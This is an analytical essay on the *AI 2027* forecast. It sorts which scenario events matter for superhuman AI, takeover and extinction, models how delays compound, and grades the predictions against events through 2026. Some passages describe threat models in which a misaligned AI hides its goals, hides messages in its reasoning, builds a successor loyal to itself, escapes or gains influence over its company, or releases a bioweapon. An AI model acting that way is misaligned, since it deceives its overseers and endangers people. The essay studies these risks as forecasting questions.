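Which stages belong on a list depends on the outcome being estimated. A reader who finds the theft of Agent-2 far-fetched has a reason to doubt the race ending as written, but little reason to doubt that AI will outperform the best human researchers. *AI 2027* contains at least four outcomes: superhuman AI researchers, superintelligence within about a year of automated coding, a takeover by AI, and human extinction. Critics often attack an event that matters for one of these outcomes, and defenders reply by arguing for a different one.

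### What each outcome needs

An event is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, meaning P(outcome | no event) = 0. An event is helpful if it makes the outcome more likely but the outcome is possible without it. If the outcome is about as likely without the event as with it, the outcome barely depends on the event.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will reason in a form people can't read. If it does, the chance of a takeover is 50%, and if it doesn't, 20%. The overall chance is then:

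0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

If researchers later find a way to keep AI reasoning readable, the chance of a takeover falls from 32% to 20%. Someone who had wrongly treated unreadable reasoning as necessary for a takeover would have first estimated the chance at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and would now lower that estimate to zero.

Five of the main events in *AI 2027* sort roughly as follows:

| Event | Superhuman AI researchers | Superintelligence within about a year | AI takeover | Human extinction |
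|---|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2's weights | Can do without | Can do without | Helpful | Helpful, by way of takeover |
| AI memory and reasoning become unreadable | Helpful | Helpful | Very helpful | Helpful, by way of takeover |
| The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Can do without | Can do without | Very helpful | Helpful, by way of takeover |
| Robots build a new economy | Can do without | Can do without, if better algorithms are enough | Helpful | Very helpful |
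| AI releases a bioweapon | Can do without | Can do without | Can do without | Helpful, as one of several means |

None of the five is strictly necessary for any of the outcomes, though some come close.

OpenBrain builds its superhuman researcher without any help from the thieves. The theft matters to the race because it helps China narrow its lag from about six months in mid-2026 to two by the time the committee meets. But the pressure to continue could come from elsewhere. Harms, who criticised the blogger's five stages, had gone through the scenario month by month in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 essay for his research institute, MIRI. He doubted that China would steal the weights by February 2027. He thought it might nationalise its AI companies instead and provoke a similar American reaction, so he didn't think the theft mattered much to the overall story. He also expected several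 American companies to stay nearly level. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said he too now thinks a close race between them is more likely, and that it could be worse in one respect because the companies don't trust each other.

In the story, unreadable memory lets Agent-3 reason for longer without writing its thoughts down, which helps make it a superhuman coder. It also makes those thoughts hard for people to check, but Kokotajlo and colleagues list other developments that could have the same effect. Developers might, for example, train models to think in an efficient artificial language, or train their English reasoning to look so tidy that the models learn to hide messages in it. Kokotajlo and colleagues also accept that the first AI systems to automate AI research may still reason in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly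 different and more optimistic". So they think superhuman researchers could arrive without unreadable memory. Marcus counted it among his improbable longshots, which is a fair objection to the race ending but not to a forecast about AI research.

The committee's vote changes when superintelligence arrives by only four months. In the story, it arrives in December 2027 if the committee votes to continue and in April 2028 if it votes to stop. The vote matters for the takeover, because Agent-4 can design a successor loyal to itself only if OpenBrain lets it keep working. A chief executive or a president could make that decision instead of a committee. The takeover requires somebody to keep trusting a misaligned system, or the system to escape.

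Lifland thinks escaping would usually be a worse strategy for the AI than staying inside the company, where it can gain influence over the company and then the government. The leading companies control most of the powerful chips, so an escaped system would probably fall behind the ones still inside, and people would unite against it if they noticed. Still, he can imagine an AI escaping because it doesn't know how to make its successor share its goals. A vote to shut down Agent-4 would therefore make a takeover less likely without ruling it out.

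### Robots, the bioweapon and extinction

In the story, the robot economy starts in 2028, after superintelligence, so it can't be a cause of superintelligence. Some sceptics think it would have to come first. Alexander's blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates two kinds of bottleneck that they expect. A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, and regulations or the time it takes to build factories could slow the automation of the economy. If both are serious, AI would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the extra chips to get a little smarter again. Reaching superintelligence this way would take decades and would depend on machines that can build things.

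The scenario's argument against the first bottleneck is that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. Alexander notes that better algorithms account for about half of the scaling-up of AI since 2020. But researchers also had more and more chips for their experiments during those years, so this doesn't prove that algorithms could keep improving without more chips. Whether superintelligence can do without robots depends on whether algorithms can keep improving this way. A critic who thinks superintelligence does need robots has a much more important objection than one who doubts the number of robots.

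The takeover depends less on the robots. Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, before there are many robots, when officials already rely on AI that works against them. The AI then waits until 2030 to be very sure it can survive without people. If Marcus is right about the car factories, an AI that killed everyone in 2030 would have nobody to repair its power stations, which is a reason to expect extinction later, or not at all.

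The bioweapon matters only to the extinction outcome, and Lifland describes it as just the mechanism the team happened to choose. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) raises a good objection to this detail. If AI has cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 and progress then accelerates, people in mid-2030 should have wearable devices that can make and inject a defence against any infection or poison. But the essay concedes that this argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Harms doubts that a superintelligence would need a bioweapon, since ordinary robots might be enough.

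The same event can serve a different purpose in another scenario. Lifland recalls one in which AI releases a disease much earlier and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. In that scenario the AI uses the bioweapon to take over, so good biological defences might prevent the takeover itself.

Even a completed takeover need not end in extinction. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thought keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial growth only slightly. The AI could, for instance, move everyone to Antarctica, and might do so if it cared about humans even a tiny amount. Or it might kill people because they posed a small risk, but keep scans of their brains.

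Suppose someone thinks an AI takeover has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 45% chance of causing extinction. Extinction by this route then has an 18% chance. If a critic persuaded this person that AI would almost certainly spare humanity after a takeover, their estimate for the takeover itself would still be 40%.

### The numbers behind the fast pace

The sorting so far leaves out what "superintelligence within about a year" most depends on, because it isn't an event in the plot. Lifland explained that the team first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next if they did all the work themselves. They then divided by how much AI would speed up the research. As a rough illustration from memory, he supposed that people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and that the coder makes research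 five times faster:

3 years ÷ 5 = 0.6 years, or about seven months

If the coder only doubled the speed, the same step would take 18 months. In the story it takes five months, from March to August 2027, and superintelligence arrives four months after that. A reader could accept the spies, the committee and the robots but reject this timetable by changing one number, or could accept the timetable while finding the whole plot silly.

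Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the progress they describe during 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, a year of progress would take five years. Every event could still happen in the same order, but governments and rival companies would have much longer to react, so some of the later ones probably wouldn't happen.

### Late or never

Marcus writes that if any of the longshots fails to arrive on time, the whole timeline moves back. A few sentences later he writes, "If any single step doesn't transpire, the entire scenario falls apart." These claims are compatible, because the first is about a step that happens late and the second is about a step that never happens, but they support different conclusions.

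A delayed step in a scenario delays the outcome. A step that never happens makes the scenario false as written, which was almost certain anyway, but it prevents an outcome only if the outcome requires that step and nothing else can replace it. Marcus multiplies eight 5% chances, which doesn't allow for delay because he treats each condition as either met or not met.

Most of his evidence from the history of AI concerns delays. By his count in 2025, the driverless cars due in 2017 had reached only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. Google announced an AI system in 2018 for doing everyday tasks by telephone, and he says it still hasn't fully materialised. These cases support his view that *AI 2027* underestimates the remaining time "by years if not decades". They are weaker evidence that the steps will never happen, though he thinks some might not, such as AI going completely beyond human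 control.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, one after another, and each has a 70% chance of being on time, independently of the others. Each missed step costs six months. The chance that everything happens on the stated date is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of exactly two misses is 10 × 0.3² × 0.7³, or 31%, because there are ten ways to choose which two steps are late. The full results are:

| Late steps | Total delay | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
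|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 6 months | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 year | 31% | 84% |
| 3 | 18 months | 13% | 97% |
| 4 | 2 years | 3% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 30 months | 0.2% | 100% |

The outcome has a 17% chance of coming on the stated date and an 84% chance of coming within a year of it. A critic who says the schedule will probably slip and a defender who says the forecast is probably about right are therefore both right. They disagree only if the critic takes 17% as the probability of the outcome, or the defender takes 84% as the probability of the date.

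Each step is most likely to happen on time, but the most likely result for the whole sequence is that one step is late and the outcome arrives six months after the date in the title.

The effect of a late step also depends on how the steps fit together. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 combines two breakthroughs, the new form of memory and a better way to learn from difficult tasks. If researchers work on both at once and both are six months late, Agent-3 is six months late, not a year. If all five steps in the example ran in parallel, the chance of meeting the date would still be only 17%, but the outcome would be at most six months late.

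Links between the steps matter too. Lifland expects slow progress to follow a late start. If AI automates coding within a year, for instance, that suggests it didn't take much extra computing power or research, and the next milestones will probably take less as well. In the extreme case, the five steps are either all on time or all late. The chance of arrival by the stated date is then 70%, up from 17%, but the chance of arrival within a year of it is also 70%, down from 84%, because any delay lasts the full 30 months.

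### Long delays and blocked steps

The example is kind to the scenario because no miss costs more than six months. Suppose instead that each step has a 70% chance of being on time, a 20% chance of being six months late and a 10% chance of being five years late. The chance of meeting the stated date is still 17%. But the chance of arrival within a year drops from 84% to 55%, and there is a 41% chance that the outcome comes at least five years late:

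1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Lifland described one way a modest shortfall could cause a long delay. Spending on chips and the number of AI researchers have both been growing too fast to keep up the pace, so he expects growth in both to slow a great deal in the 2030s unless AI has automated much of the work by then. If AGI needed ten times more computing power than expected, the delay would be one year with computing power growing tenfold every year, but five years if growth had slowed to tenfold every five years.

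If a missed step is permanently blocked, the outcome never arrives, rather than arriving five years late. If each of the five steps has a 10% chance of being impossible and the outcome needs all of them, it still has a 55% chance of arriving within a year of the stated date, but now it has a 41% chance of never arriving. For the first few years after that date, nobody could tell by waiting whether the outcome was delayed or impossible. They would need to know why the step was missing, for example whether researchers lacked computing power or the method could never work.

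A missed step matters less when something else can do the same job. If half of the impossible steps have such a substitute, each step has only a 5% chance of blocking the outcome, and the chance that the outcome never happens falls from 41% to 23%. So it matters that Kokotajlo and colleagues could name other ways for AI reasoning to become unreadable. A critic who shows that one invention won't work has to consider the substitutes before concluding that the outcome is impossible.

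Delaying one outcome can also prevent another. Harms recalled Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he was much less worried about superintelligence if it came after 2030. Harms agreed, and thought people would probably be safe if they got to 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 60% if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and 30% if it arrives in 2035. A seven-year delay then halves the risk of takeover, even though superintelligence is as certain as before. So the reply to Marcus that a late step "only" moves the date is correct for superintelligence but may not be for takeover and extinction.

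### Why surprises mostly make things later

In his 2025 essay, Harms called *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth", although he admired it and expected much the same future. He compared its method to planning a software project or a building by imagining the most plausible next step, and people who plan this way usually finish late. He wrote that the real world has wars, terrorist attacks, tariffs on chips, new laws and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Lifland has conceded that the story has too few wild events. Harms also argues that some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, would speed AI up, but not as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down.

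The imbalance has a simple cause. A step that should take six months can't finish more than six months early, but it can finish any number of years late. Suppose that each of five steps has a 15% chance of coming three months early and a 15% chance of coming 18 months late, and is otherwise on time. Good and bad surprises are equally common, yet the average delay for the whole sequence is:

5 × (0.15 × 18 − 0.15 × 3) = 11.25 months

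The limit on good surprises applies only to steps that somebody still has to take. A discovery that made three of the five steps unnecessary could save years. This could happen in AI research, where one new training method might replace several planned ones, so Harms's argument is stronger for politics and factories than for algorithms.

Some bad surprises also take a long time to have any effect. Harms at first expected trouble around Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, to delay Agent-4. Another researcher pointed out that AI companies add only about 10% to their computing power each month. If deliveries stopped, a company's existing chips would still work, and after four months it would have about a third less computing power than planned. Harms then became less confident that a crisis in August would delay a model due in September.

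He adjusted the date to account for the missing surprises but did not reject the forecast. He thought the most likely year for humans to lose control was 2028, slightly later than in the story, and put the midpoint around 2030 or 2031. He also predicted that *AI 2027* would seem too fast in hindsight, and wished it had warned of this more prominently.

### Why two medians can be further apart than the median gap

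Adding up sensible estimates for each step can produce too early a date, even without dramatic surprises. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for an automated coder, meaning AI that can replace all of a company's human programmers. His median for AI that beats top human experts at essentially every cognitive task was about 2035. Although those dates are three years apart, his median for the gap between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. Adding that gap to 2032 gives about 2033, which is earlier than his own median of 2035.

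He explained that the later date is the sum of two uncertain periods, both with a long tail of possible delays. An invented example gives nearly the same figures. Let the coder arrive in 2030, 2032 or 2035, each equally likely, and let the gap be zero, one or five years, also equally likely and independent of the coder's date. There are nine equally likely combinations:

| Automated coder arrives | No gap | One-year gap | Five-year gap |
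|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2032 | 2032 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 2035 | 2035 | 2036 | 2040 |

The median date for the coder is 2032 and the median gap is one year, but the median of the nine dates is 2035, three years after the coder's median. A long wait for the coder or a long gap is enough to make the final date late, even if the other is short.

A scenario writer who used both medians, putting the coder in 2032 and adding a one-year gap, would end up in 2033. But only four of the nine combinations finish by then, so that date is more likely than not to be too early. If a late coder always came with a long gap, the possible dates would be 2030, 2033 and 2040, and the median date would equal the sum of the two medians. Lifland thinks the two periods are strongly linked, but by his own figures the link is far from perfect.

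He gave a median of two years for the longer period from an automated coder to superintelligence, and roughly a one in five chance that it would take more than ten. *AI 2027* allows nine months to reach superintelligence from its superhuman coder, a somewhat more capable system than an automated coder. By the time of the interview, he thought a slower pace than the story's was more likely, though he still considered a gap of less than a year quite plausible.

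## How the detailed scenarios have fared so far

By December 2026, readers can check all of *What 2026 looks like* and the 2025 and 2026 parts of *AI 2027* against what happened. They can count the details that came true, measure how fast events moved compared with the story, or ask whether rival forecasters did better. None of these methods shows what probability someone should have assigned to the story when it was written.

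### What a count of correct details measures

*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a market that uses play money, let people bet on single details of the scenario. In October 2025 they gave these chances:

| Detail | Chance |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company earns $45 billion in 2026 | 70% |
| The mainstream view of AI changes from passing hype to "the next big thing" | 67% |
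| A public model uses 10²⁷ operations in training by the end of 2025 | 57% |
| AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches | 45% |
| China nationalises AI research | 13% |

The five probabilities average about 50%, so a grader should expect about half the details to come true, however strongly they depend on each other. But the chance of all five coming true can't exceed 13%, and would be 1.6% if they were independent. The share of details that come true is therefore some evidence of how likely the details were on average, but almost no evidence of how likely the whole scenario was.

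A writer can also raise the share of correct details by adding safe predictions. Someone who got 5 details out of 10 right could have scored 15 out of 20 by adding ten near-certainties, such as that AI companies would release new models, without making the story any more probable. Counting details also gives a minor one, such as a street protest, the same weight as the core outcome.

A high count of correct details is also weaker evidence of skill if the details depend on each other. For example, twenty correct details that all follow from one good guess about data centres are closer to one success than to twenty.

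### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

The most systematic outside check is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), whose author graded 35 predictions from the first three years of Kokotajlo's 2021 story:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

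Predictions for later years were less accurate, as one would expect in a story where each year builds on the one before. The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), and every wrong prediction rated at least 3. One of the most impressive correct predictions was that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recoup their training costs within a year or so. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, so it was neither rigorous nor fully independent.

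For comparison, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, got 33 of 69 predictions fully right, or 48%. Kokotajlo's 54% is a good result because he was predicting up to three years ahead, though nobody has checked whether the two sets of predictions were equally hard. There is no sign that putting predictions into a story made the individual predictions less accurate.

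Kokotajlo reviewed the story in an interview with Clara Collier and thought that reality had stayed closer to it than even he expected (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He had foreseen chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that call on each other and check each other's work, and he got the years about right. He placed the fight between the United States and China over chip exports in 2024, two years later than it happened. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by his count the number is already in the billions.

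His misses are more useful for the dispute about details, because several of them have the same source. In the story, AI propaganda and censorship grow rapidly from 2024, and by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. Almost none of this happened on the scale he described. Kokotajlo now thinks he may have gone wrong by assuming that technology companies would keep using moderation to favour the left, which would drive their opponents to build platforms of their own. One doubtful assumption therefore accounts for a whole group of wrong details. (He also thinks the propaganda may exist without anyone being able to measure it.)

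He also wrongly expected chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, an error unrelated to propaganda.

Kokotajlo was also wrong about how developers would produce useful AI agents, though he correctly expected the agents in 2025. He thought developers would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. Someone who had treated training on games as a necessary stage would have given the agents too low a probability.

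### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario instead of counting correct predictions. A score of 1 means that a quantity grew as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated that overall progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on pace.

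| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly kept pace with the forecast. The average of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. The AI Futures Project reasonably preferred to average by category, because it thought computing power was less informative than what the models could do, and this lowered the result to between 58% and 66%.

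METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a programming task can be (in human working time) before models fail more than one time in five. Progress on this measure was running at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

By July, newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of this rise may have come from their decision to stop grading some older predictions, including predicted benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had proved much too high.

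The authors thought their section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very close to what happened, but the August review also found the first clear failure in the plot. In the section on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them more resources. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that this had apparently not happened. The leading American companies also had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the story. But the best Chinese models were roughly as far behind as predicted, at about four to six months.

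### Outside graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the predictions, estimated the uncertain quantities and graded themselves. Others have checked the scenario, mostly with less formal methods and similar results.

In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August had come true in September, and called them late "by weeks, not months". But Kokotajlo and colleagues had published the scenario only four months before August. If events due in four months take five, they are moving at 80% of the predicted pace, and at that pace an event predicted for 32 months ahead would happen eight months late.

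A year after publication, the author of *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), who works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection with the AI Futures Project, had sorted 53 predictions:

| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Excluding the untestable predictions raises the share to 61%, and also excluding the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. The grader noticed that most of the predicted AI capabilities came later than forecast, while the security and political developments tended to come earlier. One early development was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. The tracker's author matched it to Agent-2, which puts it about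 a year ahead of the forecast.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared Mythos with the scenario's description of Agent-1, whose training in coding also makes it a good hacker in late 2025. By that comparison, Mythos came a few months late. FutureSearch had supplied the most sceptical forecast for the scenario's appendix. In the update, it was looking for resemblances and said it couldn't measure how many details were right.

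Some of the matches between AI 2027 and real events are loose. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the order. FutureSearch saw the same political logic in both, but a strict grader would count them as different events. FutureSearch called the parallels unnerving but moved its median forecast for superhuman coding by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

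The blog Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection. Its author argued that the most important number is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the authors had scored themselves at only 17% on this measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mainly from a revised starting point. Suppose, for example, that forecasters think AI makes research 20% faster today and expect 40% in a year. A year later, they conclude that the speed-up was really 5% at the start and is now 25%. It has grown by 20 points, as predicted, but measured from the old starting point of 20%, it has grown by only 5 points, a quarter of the predicted increase.

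The critic was right that the speed-up from AI was well below the scenario's level in early 2026, but it had been rising at about the expected rate, as the authors said. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, though. An early trial by METR found that AI tools slowed programmers down. A later one found a speed-up of between 4% and 20%, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic AI users had been less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of four times.

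### How the authors' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts moved later for nine months and then moved back toward earlier dates. In this table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and an automated coder is again AI that can replace a company's programmers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
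| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland pushed back his forecast in the summer of 2025 partly because the group had corrected its model and partly because of evidence that AI was slowing programmers down. The forecast moved earlier again in the spring of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group had thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months, and now put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. Coding agents had also become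 much more useful. Lifland's AXRP interview appeared in August 2026 but was recorded earlier, so the dates he gave in it, 2032 and 2035, were already out of date when it was released.

Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all. They mean an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human researchers. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The group's members put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

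Their main evidence was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the same general measure had been the furthest behind the scenario.

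This is strong evidence if METR is right, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, and they could not settle on an explanation for the error. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which extend recent trends, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

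Kokotajlo's date has returned to 2027, but anyone who followed his median from April 2025 to November 2026 would have planned for 2028, then for the end of 2030, then for something much sooner. His forecast always gave 2027 a substantial chance, and this is a better reason to take him seriously than the date's return.

### The sceptics' dates and the rival forecasts

In 2025 Marcus doubted that reliable AI agents would be advancing AI research by the end of that year. He was largely right. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that period and found that AI was helping a good deal with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. But METR estimated that by November 2026 AI was speeding up a leading company's progress considerably, so Marcus's doubt would have been a poor guide to 2026.

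Marcus's judgement on mathematics fared worse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of rapid progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) recalls the exchange in a comparison of forecasts from the previous 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date was about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

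| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
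| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still far too low on both tests. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. That ranking relies on its authors' own estimate of 70% to 90%, and it compares the scenario they thought most likely with other people's median forecasts. But the revenue figures don't depend on anyone's grading, and even *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue.

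Boldness alone has not made forecasts reliable. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Forecasters in a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model got 81%. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore made the same error as their rivals in overestimating SWE-bench progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

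### Whether the predictions slipped together

If events move at 65% of a story's pace, an event predicted for four months ahead happens about two months late, and one predicted for 32 months ahead happens about 17 months late. Someone checking dates would count two misses, or fifteen if the story had fifteen dates, but the author made only one mistake, about the pace, and correcting that number would fix every date.

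Lifland and Kokotajlo used their grading this way. They slowed the story to 65% of its original pace, so the period from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, fell between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then added about another year at the end because they expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow.

The scores fit a single shared delay only loosely, though. If every measure had been delayed equally, each would have scored about 65%, but the speed-up of research scored 17%, company value 44%, and revenue more than 100%. The overall figure averaged quantities that had moved quite differently in the first nine months.

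During 2026, the length of tasks AI could complete, the usefulness of coding agents, revenue and company values all grew quickly, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research rose too. Todd traces most of his early errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, so when the fast trend continued, his forecasts were too low on many tests.

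Forecasts built from separate components can go wrong when errors in the components add up. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong quoted Alexander's review of a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had combined estimates of spending, chip prices and algorithms to predict when advanced AI would arrive. She came close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Several smaller errors were in the same direction, so they made the forecast worse instead of cancelling out.

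The predictions about AI capabilities and revenue are therefore linked, though not rigidly. A critic who multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent will get too low a result, for the same reason as with Silver's six stages. The link also means the authors deserve less credit for getting many predictions right. If one correct judgement about the pace of AI produced ten correct predictions, the authors have shown good judgement about pace, but much less about spies or whistleblowers.

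The political details have been more independent of the pace of AI. China did not merge its AI projects in mid-2026, even though AI was advancing at most of the predicted speed, and the companies' security also fell short of the prediction. So it makes sense to assign one probability to the pace of AI and then multiply it by the probability of each political event given that pace. Most of the improbability of *AI 2027* as written then comes from its political events.

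### What nobody can score before the end of 2027

A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which things carry on much as before until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Nearly everything graders have checked comes from the first story. The superhuman coder, the superhuman researcher, Agent-4's hidden goals and the committee's vote all come later.

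Kokotajlo told Collier that he expects *AI 2027* to be harder to get right than his 2021 story. It looks fewer years ahead but includes more changes in technology, such as AI that learns continuously and entirely new designs. His record since 2021 covers the steps from chatbots to agents, so it is some evidence that he can foresee the next few steps, but weak evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research.

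Some of the claims may stay ungraded even after their dates have passed. Another reader of the February grading pointed out that test scores and revenue are graded precisely, but nobody can yet measure whether a model shares its makers' goals. If an AI system hid its intentions as well as Agent-4 does at first, a grader in 2027 would see nothing unusual.

The sceptics' forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) expects that by the end of that year AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers and will not substantially speed up software projects. In a reply to the post, Lifland agreed with most of these predictions as a median forecast, since he then thought there was roughly an 80% chance that progress would be slower than in *AI 2027*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that by mid-2027 Anthropic's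 forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 will have clearly proved wrong, though it allows that AI may have doubled the speed of research engineering by then.

In 2025 the same outcome in 2027 could have satisfied both Lifland and this sceptic, but since the November update it can't. Suppose Lifland now gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and the sceptic gives it 10%. If it arrives, the result favours Lifland by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1, which would count against Lifland's forecast more than it would have counted against Kokotajlo's original one. But Lifland's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so if governments or companies did so in 2027, the absence of a superhuman researcher would be much weaker evidence against it.
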